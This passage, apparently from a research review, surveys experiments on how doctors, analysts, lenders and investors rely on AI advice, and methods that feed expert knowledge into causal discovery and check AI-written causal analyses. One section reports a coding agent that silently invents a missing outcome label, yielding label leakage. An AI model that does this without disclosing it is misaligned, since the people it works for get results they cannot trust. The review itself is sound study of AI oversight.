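Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich changed only the source of the signal, which is the kind of comparison that critics of the ChatGPT trial wanted. Doctors responded less to a signal when they were told it came from AI, so they evidently don't defer to AI in general. But the experiment compared two yes-or-no signals of known and modest accuracy, one of them from a hypothetical tool. ChatGPT's paragraphs may persuade doctors in ways that a bare "positive" doesn't. The researchers also chose the signals at random without specifying whether each fictitious patient was infected, so the experiment can't show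 how well doctors recognize a wrong signal.

### A digital twin that clinicians trusted

*DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital twin for head and neck cancer, which simulates how an individual patient would respond to different treatments. The clinician enters the patient's details and a possible treatment plan, and the system shows the predicted risks of death, recurrence and serious side effects. It also recommends whether to add chemotherapy before radiation, chemotherapy during radiation, or neck surgery.

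These claims about treatment effects come from the records of 526 patients treated at one US cancer centre between 2003 and 2013. The system compares treated and untreated patients who were similar and had a similar chance of getting the treatment, but it can match them only on recorded features, so hidden confounders could bias the claims.

While developing the system, Wentzel and colleagues noticed that some clinicians trusted their own experience over the model, while others trusted the model even when its output made no sense. They therefore designed the screen to encourage doubt. It shows a second prediction, based on similar past patients, next to the model's, and a disagreement between the two is supposed to make the clinician pause.

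*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the developers of an AI system saw clinicians "trusting unconditionally" its predictions, including some that the developers knew were incorrect. The system explained each prediction with a gallery of similar patients. Clinicians who had helped to build the system liked the gallery, but others neither used it nor saw its value.

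This is an anecdote, and Marai and colleagues don't report how many clinicians they observed, which predictions were wrong, whether anyone treated a patient differently as a result, or how often clinicians rejected correct predictions. They knew which predictions were wrong, so they could have counted how often clinicians accepted wrong and correct ones, which would have been much better evidence.

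The contrast with the Danish doctors may arise because they were shown an unfamiliar tool and told that it was wrong fairly often, while people who use a cancer centre's software probably expect it to be good. Clinicians on the same team attribute trust in some of its related tools to rigorous validation on patients from several international centres. But, as with the pneumonia model, accurate predictions don't show that a system is right about what another treatment would have done, and a busy oncologist could easily miss the difference.

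*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a larger trial in clinical practice, found no sign that doctors were copying an AI system's conclusions. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support from those of doctors without it, and the notes didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the trial didn't deliberately supply wrong advice. The notes might also be similar because doctors checked the chatbot's assessments and agreed with them, or never read them.

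## Experiments with data analysts, lenders and investors

A data analyst who doubts an AI-written analysis can open the data and rerun the code, which a doctor usually can't do with a treatment recommendation. That should make some faults easier to catch. But the data won't include a confounder that nobody recorded, so it matters whether analysts question the assumptions or only check the calculation.

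### What analysts look at

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes how 22 employees of a large software company reviewed analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Each participant first did a practice task that contained an error, so they knew the AI could be wrong. They completed 52 reviews, and 39 of the analyses they reviewed were faulty. In one faulty analysis, the AI was asked how many items bought in November had been returned, and it counted units instead of different products.

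In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analyst started with the AI's procedure, reading the explanation or the code. Analysts who noticed a possible problem often checked it against the data. Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors the analysts caught, but their step-by-step records allow a rough estimate. Analysts raised a concern in 28 of the 39 reviews of faulty analyses and in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct ones. They evidently had some ability to tell the two apart, but they raised no concern in the other 11 reviews of faulty analyses, and some of the 28 concerns may not have been about the real error.

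One analyst went through the original order data by hand and still approved the wrong count of returns. The analyst had used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, so the AI's answer matched. The same could easily happen with a causal analysis, because anyone who adjusts for the AI's list of confounders will reproduce its estimate.

Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, such as what it took a column to mean. But the tasks involved only filtering, grouping and counting data, with no statistical models, so the study can't show whether analysts would question a causal assumption.

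Later studies suggest that many people mainly check what they can see. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 data visualization practitioners verify the output of language models. Eight look for visible errors, five spot-check individual values, five compare summary statistics with the source data, and only two read through the code. These checks would catch a corrupted column, but they wouldn't help with the earlier drug table, where every number is correct and the crude comparison makes a useful drug look deadly. Consulting trusted outside sources, as two practitioners do, might help in that case.

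*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents, apparently on programming work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. So a manager can't judge a review by how much checking the reviewer did or how confident the reviewer was.

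Existing beliefs may make this worse. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when the estimates agreed with their own initial errors. An analyst who already thinks a marketing campaign worked may not look hard for reasons to doubt it.

People with statistical training also disagree about which analyses are faulty. Miao and colleagues had reviewers with PhD-level training judge AI-written analyses for major errors, and the reviewers' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experts disagree this much, a measured catch rate for causal errors will depend heavily on which experts decide what counts as an error.

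### A model that predicts its own label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave twenty professionals, from designers to data scientists, 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The participants worked with an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task description mentioned that the data didn't record who had left.

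Without guidance, the agent makes up the missing label. For example, it might mark everyone who works long hours and rarely meets their manager as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model will be over 90% accurate, but it has only learned the agent's own rule. Data scientists call this *label leakage*, and it occurred in 11 of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model.

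Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the assumptions, and they finished less. The time limit probably made this trade-off worse, because the company originally gave job applicants several days for the task.

Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but they did not do better work. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude. The experiment's result fits that distinction and suggests that a bank would learn little about its exposure to faulty analyses by asking staff whether they trust the software.

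The study had only 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. The task was also predictive rather than causal. But a personnel director who saw such a notebook could easily conclude that long hours cause people to quit, even though the data contained no information about anyone quitting.

### Business readers and missing explanations

Many people who commission an analysis can't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten marketing and sales professionals on eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the analyses, and participants saw a plain-language explanation of each. Every analysis had at least one flaw. The study encouraged scepticism, because each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes and the three best performers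 earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

Participants caught no flaw consistently, and some flaws that could have led to bad decisions were missed by everyone. Several of the questions were causal, although Virk and Liu don't present the study as a test of causal reasoning. One was why sales peaked on certain dates. The AI's analysis ignored holidays, and most participants missed this, although it is common knowledge in marketing that holidays affect sales. Ignoring holidays would also exaggerate the estimated effect of promotions if the company ran most of them around holidays, because holidays would then be a confounder.

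Participants were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones. None named a variable that the AI should have added to its predictors of sales. This is perhaps the most worrying result for causal analysis, because an omitted confounder is a missing step.

In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into separate steps. This helped participants catch one fairly obvious flaw, in which the AI tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to search prices from $800 to $1,200. Eight of nine participants caught it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the steps also came with alternative methods, only four of nine caught it. The samples are very small, and a newer model might have mentioned holidays without prompting, but the participants' difficulty in noticing omissions seems less likely to have changed.

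### Charts that look causal

Readers can also infer a causal claim that the analysis never made. Cindy Xiong and colleagues studied this in three online experiments published in 2020. One example showed that students who ate breakfast more often had higher grades. In their ratings, participants agreed strongly both that breakfast and grades were correlated and that one caused the other.

Participants' causal belief was strongest when they saw text or bar charts and weaker when they saw scatter plots, which show each observation as a dot. Their existing beliefs about breakfast probably explain some of the agreement, but they can't explain a difference between charts of the same relationship.

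Further experiments separated the type of chart from the amount of *aggregation*, meaning how far the designer had combined individual observations into groups. More aggregation tended to go with stronger causal beliefs, probably because two averages side by side resemble the result of an experiment. Once aggregation was taken into account, lines and dots looked more causal than bars, which suggests that bar charts themselves are not the problem.

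A lender that plots the default rate for customers with high and low credit limits would produce this kind of picture. A scatter plot of individual customers might make a manager more cautious, but it would contain the same confounding. The experiments measured agreement with statements rather than decisions, so they don't show how many readers would act on the mistake.

People can tell a correlation from an effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews evidence that people draw different conclusions from watching something happen and from making it happen. It describes economic experiments on what people do with a mistaken causal model as "still nascent".

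### Lenders with a risk score

The lending experiments mostly concern predictions. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published a study in which online workers predicted whether borrowers would default, with or without a computer-generated risk score. The workers earned more for accurate predictions. The score improved their predictions in some versions of the experiment, but they couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better.

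Someone who follows the score to the same extent every time will over-rely on it when it is wrong and under-rely on it when it is right. Their average reliance could look reasonable and hide both errors.

A better forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment with 2,140 members of the public included a task about government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk, and this shift reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A government might accept some defaults to help people repair their homes, and a score that shows only the risk of default can draw attention away from that goal.

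Professional lenders have knowledge that online workers lack. In a field experiment published in 2020, Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta let randomly chosen business lenders adjust the output of an AI credit model. They concluded that this discretion improved lending outcomes. The finding supports the earlier point that loan officers can know things the file doesn't record, and it suggests that departing from the software's output is not always under-reliance.

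An older trial by Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar gave credit scores to the committees that approve small-business loans at a bank. The scores made the committees more productive and lending more profitable. Committee members also put in more effort when they merely expected a score, so part of the benefit came from better use of information they already had.

These two field studies are the most realistic evidence on lending, but neither included deliberately wrong advice to test whether lenders would catch it. Both also tested forecasts of which borrowers would repay. A lender who corrects these forecasts well may be no better than others at judging whether a higher credit limit *causes* default.

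### Investors who preferred the worse adviser

Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues came closer to testing bad advice in a 2025 laboratory study, in which 64 participants discussed investments with advisers built on language models. The advisers were often good at finding out what an investor wanted. When they misjudged this, they either had little influence or steered the investor towards unsuitable assets.

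Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They preferred extroverted advisers and trusted them more, although those advisers gave worse advice. An investment firm that chose its chatbot by customer satisfaction could therefore choose one that advises customers less well.

The participants were not professional investors, and the question was whether an asset suited a person's needs and preferences, not whether a factor such as a company's value score causes higher returns. Market outcomes wouldn't quickly show whether a causal claim of that kind is right, since even a correct one can be followed by several years of losses.

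### After people see an error

People might learn to be careful by watching a tool fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

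The last column of the table is a simple benchmark, calculated as $0.50 times the success rate that the participant had seen.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants relied on the tool slightly less when they saw more errors. On this benchmark, the tool was worth 20 cents less with five errors than with one, but the average bid was only 6 cents lower. The low bids after one error look like under-reliance, but participants might instead have disliked the risk of losing money, or expected to do worse than in the demonstration because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Neither explanation fully accounts for how little the bids fell. Someone who expected only 60% of the observed success rate would have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents as errors increased.

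Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25), although Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy failures to put people off more. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI reacted more strongly, bidding about 9 cents less than other participants after five failures on easy diagrams.

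Earlier research found that people abandon simple algorithms after even minor mistakes and forgive human advisers more readily, a pattern called *algorithm aversion*. But in an investment experiment by Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle, young adults did not lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human fund manager after seeing it err.

All this learning depends on recognizing the error. Participants in the diagram experiment could see that a diagram was wrong, and they later received a summary of the tool's results. A lender who raises credit limits because of bad advice sees only that more customers have defaulted, and may blame the economy. Reliance on wrong causal advice could persist for years, even among people who would quickly stop using a tool that drew bad diagrams.

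According to Ambuehl and colleagues, several studies have found that biases in judgment persist, sometimes in slightly weaker form, when experimenters raise the stakes by orders of magnitude. In experiments that pay 50 cents, participants' lack of professional knowledge is therefore probably a bigger limitation than the small stakes.

None of these experiments measured how many finance professionals catch a wrong causal analysis. Researchers could test this with the earlier credit-limit example. They could show some loan officers a report that high limits reduce defaults by 2.8 percentage points, based on customers whose limits underwriters had set, and ask whether the lender should raise everyone's limit. Other officers would receive a correctly adjusted report, which shows that high limits increase defaults by 5 points. The share who accept the first report would measure over-reliance,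 and the share who reject the second would measure under-reliance. A third group with only the raw records would show whether either report was better than none.

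## Methods that put expert knowledge into the causal model

None of the marketing professionals in the previous section named a variable missing from the AI's analysis. This is a reason to consult experts earlier, while someone is still drawing the causal graph. A doctor who wouldn't notice that a finished report omits frailty might well mention frailty when asked why colleagues prescribe a drug to some patients and not others.

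### Required arrows, forbidden arrows and time order

The simplest method is to list arrows that the graph must contain and arrows that it must not. A discovery algorithm then searches only the graphs that fit the list.

Time order is especially useful because a later event can't affect an earlier one, so a single date can rule out many arrows. Five variables can form 29,281 graphs without cycles. If an expert knows the order in which all five took their values, that order fixes the direction of each of the ten possible arrows, and only 1,024 graphs remain. The data are then needed only to determine which arrows exist. In the earlier drug example, one date is enough to choose between the two opposite conclusions.

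Experts can give a correct answer that the analyst records wrongly. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* that the question "does X cause Y?" doesn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A loan officer who says that reminders make borrowers pay on time is right even if reminders work only by getting people to log in. In that case, a required arrow from reminders to payment would make the graph wrong. It's safer to record only that reminders affect payment, directly or indirectly, which researchers call an *ancestral constraint*. Such constraints are harder for algorithms to use, because many algorithms score each variable together with its direct causes, and an indirect effect can run through any number of other variables.

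If a list of this kind forbids an arrow that really exists, the graph will be wrong however much data the hospital collects. A less strict method gives each arrow a starting probability, which the data can then change, but Clivio and colleagues find no consensus on how to set these probabilities. When two graphs fit the data equally well, the data can't change their relative probabilities, so the result repeats the expert's view of which is more likely.

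### Asking the most useful question

An expert can't review every pair of variables in an hour. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) proposes a method that chooses which pairs to ask the expert about and allows for wrong answers.

The method starts with a large set of candidate graphs from any discovery algorithm, each weighted by its probability. The drug example needs only two candidates, one in which severity affects treatment and one in which treatment affects severity. The data fit both equally well, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

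The software then looks for the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

gain = uncertainty about the expert's answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true graph were known.

The uncertainty is the entropy of the possible answers, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. For each pair of variables, the expert can say that the first directly affects the second, that the second directly affects the first, or that neither directly affects the other. Suppose a nurse recognizes a direct link 90% of the time and gets its direction right in eight out of nine of those cases. She then gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time.

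If the software asks her about severity and treatment, the two graphs together give a 45% chance of each direction and a 10% chance of "neither", which is 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If the true graph were known, the chances would be 80% for the direction it contains and 10% for each of the other two answers, or 0.92 bits, so the gain is 0.45 bits. A question about severity and death has a gain of zero, because both graphs contain the same arrow between those two variables.

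If the nurse answers that severity affects treatment, the software multiplies each graph's weight by the probability that the nurse would give that answer if that graph were true. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| | Severity affects treatment | Treatment affects severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the nurse's answer | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.05 |
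| Weight after | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Drug's effect on the death rate | −7.5 points | +9 points |

The harmful version keeps a weight of 11% because the nurse might be wrong. In the full method, her chance of answering correctly also depends on how strong the arrow is, since experts are more likely to notice strong effects. The software repeats these steps with hundreds of graphs. When a few graphs hold most of the weight, it copies the likely ones and makes small random changes to the copies, which can produce graphs that weren't in the original set.

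Bonilla and colleagues prove that the weights concentrate on the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, under two main conditions. The right answer must always be more likely than either wrong one, and the expert must answer questions about every doubtful pair an unlimited number of times. They also assume the answers are independent once the graph is known. But a nurse who misremembers when she recorded severity will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

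The method assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, so the three possible answers leave out this important case. A doctor who knows that frailty influences both treatment and death can't say so unless frailty is already in the data. The questions are also meant to recover the whole graph, so the expert may spend time on arrows that have no bearing on the treatment effect.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on 853 cells from the Sachs protein data, the dataset CausalAgent used earlier. After 40 questions, the graphs had about 14 fewer errors on average. Some improvement was bound to happen, because the simulated expert took its answers from the same reference network used for scoring, and it gave 40 mostly correct answers about eleven proteins that form only 55 pairs. The comparison with other ways of choosing questions is more informative. Choosing questions by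 information gain worked better than choosing them at random on the protein data, and on 50 human genes it was clearly ahead of all the alternatives after 100 questions. It also matched or beat them when the simulated expert was biased towards one direction or much less reliable than the software assumed.

### Three other ways to handle a fallible expert

Clivio and colleagues use an approach called *learning to defer*, which trains software to predict when the expert is right. They used the Tübingen pairs, a collection of variable pairs with known causal directions from fields including medicine and finance. For each pair, a statistical method infers the direction from the data, and an expert infers it from a written description. When the two disagree, a classifier learns to choose between them based on the description. It could learn, for example, to follow the expert on economics and the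 statistical method on physics.

The experts were two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and a set of simulated experts. GPT-4o alone was right 75.1% of the time, the statistical method bQCD 69.2%, and the two combined 79.5%. Judging from these percentages, there were about 52 test pairs, so the combination got only about two more right than GPT-4o alone. Combining GPT-4o with a weaker statistical method gave slightly worse results than GPT-4o alone. The gains were larger with the simulated experts, which were designed to be good in some fields and bad in others, the pattern the classifier is meant to detect.

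A classifier that does well on the training objective is guaranteed to choose well between the expert and the algorithm, but choosing doesn't help if both are wrong about a pair. The method needs a set of causal questions with known answers, and a hospital may have few of those.

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) describes Guess2Graph, a method that uses expert guesses only to decide the order of the statistical tests. With little data, the PC algorithm sometimes deletes a real link by mistake. A link faces more tests, and so more chances of a mistake, when its two variables are still linked to many others. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly deleting a real link, and the tests are independent, three tests have about a 27% chance of deleting it. Guess2Graph first tests the links that the expert thinks are false. If the expert is right, those links disappear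 early and the real ones face fewer tests.

Because the algorithm still bases every decision on the tests, even a terrible expert can't spoil the result once there is enough data. For limited data, Hiremath and colleagues analyze gPC-Guess, a redesigned version of PC. They prove that if the expert is right about at least half of the links, gPC-Guess is on average at least as likely to find all the right links with the expert's guesses as with random ones. The proof assumes that the expert's errors are independent from link to link and that there are no hidden common causes. It doesn't show that gPC-Guess outperforms ordinary PC. In the main simulations, gPC-Guess did so only when the expert was right about at least 70% of the links.

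Hiremath and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. With simulated experts, the score of gPC-Guess rose by up to about 30 points as the expert improved, while adding guesses to standard PC raised it by at most about 5. Experts who were worse than random lowered the score by about 8 points. On 100 rows of the Sachs data, guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 raised it by about 15 points. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because the Sachs network is well known and *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models have memorized popular causal-discovery benchmarks.

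Making Guess2Graph safe means leaving out some useful expert knowledge. In the drug example, the tests can't determine the direction of any arrow. The nurse knows the one fact that would settle the question, but Guess2Graph can't use it.

In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) run eight discovery algorithms and consult an expert where the algorithms disagree. A link that most algorithms find goes into the graph. If only a minority find it, the expert can reject it. The expert also chooses the link's direction when fewer than 90% of the algorithms that found it agree on one. The expert is not asked to add links, so the graph omits any link that all eight algorithms miss.

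This method has no formal guarantee. Tench and Demeester simulated an expert who was right about 70% of links and 90% of directions, and tested the method on seven networks, including respiratory disease and property investment. On clean data, its F1 score was significantly better than each single algorithm's in 69% to 96% of settings. Raising the number of questions from one for every four variables to two per variable increased the share of real arrows found from 40% to 56%, but reduced the share of reported arrows that were real from 84% to 66%. An expert who is wrong about 30% of links will approve many that a majority vote would have rejected.

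| Method | What the expert can change | Guarantee | Who acted as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal preference elicitation | How probable each candidate graph is | Finds the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, with unlimited independent answers that are right more often than wrong in any one way | Simulation |
| Learning to defer | The direction of an arrow, when the classifier trusts the expert | Good training performance leads to good choices between expert and algorithm | Simulation, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
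| Guess2Graph | The order of the tests | Expert errors can't spoil the result with enough data | Simulation, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Expert-guided model averaging | Links and directions on which algorithms disagree | None | Simulation |

None of these four papers reports a test with practising clinicians or financial specialists. The measured gains therefore show what would happen if experts were right as often as the simulations assume. Tench and Demeester based their percentages on language models' performance on some of the same networks, and memorization could have inflated that performance.

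### A co-pilot that involves the user

The four methods above produce a graph, but a hospital usually wants a treatment effect. *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues, 2025) describes CATE-B, a chatbot that guides the user from a data file to an effect estimate. A discovery algorithm first finds the graphs that fit the data. A language model then searches the scientific literature for evidence about arrows whose direction is unclear, and gives each one a direction, an explanation and a confidence score.

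Next, CATE-B chooses which variables to adjust for. Often several choices are valid, and it picks the one that depends least on doubtful arrows. Suppose a lender sets credit limits by income, and income affects late payment only through savings. Adjusting for either income or savings would remove the confounding. But the language model assigns only 60% confidence to the arrow from savings to late payment, because late fees might instead reduce savings. If they do, adjusting for savings would create bias but adjusting for income would still be correct, so CATE-B would adjust for income.

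The rule is sensible, but it covers only arrows that might point the wrong way, one at a time, and not unrecorded variables. It also relies on the language model's confidence scores, and Hiremath and colleagues list poor calibration as a known weakness of such models.

At the end, CATE-B lists the assumptions it made, and the user can go back and remove any that are wrong. A test on sodium intake and blood pressure, in which the true effect was 1.05, shows why this review matters. With one standard estimator, adjusting for age gave 0.97, but adjusting for both age and proteinuria (protein in the urine) gave −0.99. Proteinuria is a collider here because sodium and blood pressure both affect it. Five of the six discovery algorithms led to the right choice of adjustment variables, but FCI, an algorithm designed to allow for hidden confounders, led to a wrong choice that a kidney specialist could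 have rejected at once.

CATE-B also lets users skip the graph and adjust for every recorded variable. With this option, the same estimator gave −0.97 in the sodium test. A hurried user could easily take this shortcut and would then not see the arrows they might have objected to. Berrevoets and colleagues name clinicians among their intended users but report no user study, so nobody knows how often clinicians would catch wrong arrows or mistakenly overrule correct ones.

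### An agent that checks itself

*Causal AI Scientist*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an agent that works without the user's help. The agent's software is the *causal_agent* package mentioned at the start. A language model reads the description of the data and uses a decision tree to choose a statistical method. The agent then runs standard checks on that method. According to the *causal_agent* documentation, it chooses another method if a check fails.

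On the *CauSciBench* benchmark, the agent had the best average performance across several families of language models, although some leading models did well with other prompts. The benchmark covers the whole analysis, from choosing a method to interpreting the result, which is useful because code that runs can still give a wrong analysis. Among the AI-written causal analyses that ran in *CausalVerify* (2026), 15.5% failed verification.

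One of the agent's checks, the F-statistic, applies to instruments such as the irrigation subsidy in the earlier exam question. It measures how strongly the subsidy predicts irrigation, and a low value indicates that the estimate will be unreliable. If the subsidy also paid for terraces that reduce erosion, the estimate would be wrong, but the F-statistic would be the same because it doesn't involve erosion.

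Another check is covariate balance, which tests whether treated and untreated patients have similar recorded characteristics. In the drug example, weighting the patients by severity balances the two groups perfectly on severity. The groups would still pass this check if a third of the untreated patients and only a tenth of the treated ones were frail, because the file doesn't record frailty. They would also pass if the drug itself had made patients' illness severe, in which case the adjusted result would have the wrong sign.

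| Fault | Can a check on the data reveal it? | What outside knowledge would help |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument barely affects the treatment | Yes, a low F-statistic | |
| Treated and untreated patients differ on recorded traits | Yes, poor balance | |
| Doctors never treat some kinds of patient | Often, if the file records the trait | Treatment rules |
| The model assumes a straight line where the relationship is curved | Often, from the pattern of errors | |
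| The file lacks a confounder | No | Why doctors or lenders chose as they did |
| An instrument affects the outcome in another way | Usually not | What else the policy or gene does |
| The analysis adjusts for a mediator or collider | Usually not | When and why someone recorded the variable |

Retrying after a failed check can even make things worse. Suppose a weak instrument fails the F-test and the agent switches to ordinary regression, which passes the balance check. Regression assumes that no confounder is missing, which is the assumption the instrument was used to avoid. The agent has then replaced an assumption it could test and reject with one it can't test.

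An optional part of the agent addresses some of these gaps by having a language model propose instruments and other language models, called "critics", challenge them. The critics might mention the terraces if such schemes are common knowledge, but they are less likely to account for how one hospital decides who gets a drug.

### When the whole field is wrong

In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed encainide or flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a randomized trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

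This is the main objection to putting expert knowledge into the model. If someone had asked those cardiologists whether the drugs affected survival other than by suppressing the beats, most would presumably have said no. Suppose, as with the nurse, that a cardiologist is eight times as likely to give this answer if it is true as if it is false. Three such answers would favour the wrong graph by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1. The calculation treats the answers as independent, although the cardiologists had read the same journals. Clivio and colleagues call the assumption of independent errors unrealistic for this reason, and Bonilla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated or biased experts could reinforce a mistake.

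A language model doesn't solve the problem, because it was trained on the same literature. If CATE-B had existed in 1988, its search of medical abstracts would probably have supported the cardiologists.

One way to handle expert error is to let the data overrule the expert, as Guess2Graph does. This works for mistakes the data can expose, but data alone often can't determine an arrow's direction or reveal a hidden confounder. Software can also learn to defer less to experts in fields where they have a poor record. Its training then requires answers that don't depend on the field's shared beliefs, ideally from randomized trials. If the answers come from textbooks, the software will learn to defer to experts who agree with the textbooks. Experts can also leave a disputed arrow open and accept a range of effects, as in the method of Padh and colleagues described earlier, but they won't do this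 for an arrow that nobody in the field disputes.

A better reply is to ask experts different questions. Experts are most likely to share a mistaken belief about whether a treatment works, which is what the analysis is supposed to find out. They have much better evidence about how the data were produced, such as when nurses recorded severity, which patients doctors consider too frail for a drug, or what a loan officer asks an applicant but doesn't write down. An analyst can often check these answers against time stamps or treatment protocols, or with a colleague in another department. In the pneumonia project, the useful fact was that hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and knowing this required no theory of asthma. Facts like these wouldn't have shown that encainide was dangerous, but they could have helped an analyst see how the patients who got it differed from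 those who didn't.

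## Methods that help a person check the advice before acting

Suppose 10% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones but also overrides 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 errors remain and the reviewer adds 45 new ones, so the review lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.5%.

The general formula is

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o,

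where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means

c/o > (1 − e)/e.

When 10% of recommendations are wrong, c must be more than nine times as large as o for review to reduce errors. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of ten, just above that threshold. If the developer then improves the system so that only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the ratio must exceed 19, and the same reviewer raises the error rate from 5% to 7.25%. A hospital that upgrades its software but keeps its old review process could therefore end up with more errors than if it had dropped the review.

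The required ratio of nine assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If letting a wrong recommendation through does three times as much damage as overriding a right one, the ratio falls to three. Also, c counts only errors that are corrected, not those that are merely noticed. It excludes cases where a doctor rejects the wrong drug but prescribes another wrong one, because the patient is no better off.

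### A traffic light beside the advice

In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a way to make doctors more selective about which AI recommendations they accept. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors in the treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colour-coded traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

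This 7.6-point gain is an average across cases with flawed and sound advice, so it doesn't show how the signals affected each kind. They could have raised scores by 15.2 points on the flawed cases and left the sound ones unchanged. They could also have raised scores by 25.2 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 10 on the sound ones, if doctors became suspicious of all the advice. Both patterns produce the same average when half of the advice is wrong. If only 10% were wrong, the first would give a gain of 1.5 points and the second a loss of 6.5. Qazi and colleagues call their method a scalable way to preserve clinical judgment, but that seems premature without separate results for flawed and sound cases.

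The rating and the traffic light were based on the average output of three language models from different families. They therefore served as a second opinion as well as a nudge, similar to the auditing by a second model discussed earlier. The doctors may have thought harder about the doubtful cases or just followed the lights.

Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to catch than ChatGPT's own mistakes, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If all three models missed an unrecorded confounder, the light would be green, and a doctor who had doubted the advice might stop doubting it.

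### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to reason before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Software that gives AI advice might require people to commit to their own answer first, or might wait before showing its recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of this work that the most effective designs were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

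In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared different kinds of forcing questions in an experiment with 214 participants. An AI system wrote a plan for a writing task and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

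The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between them by user survey would probably pick the less effective one. Combining the two didn't seem to help and may have done harm.

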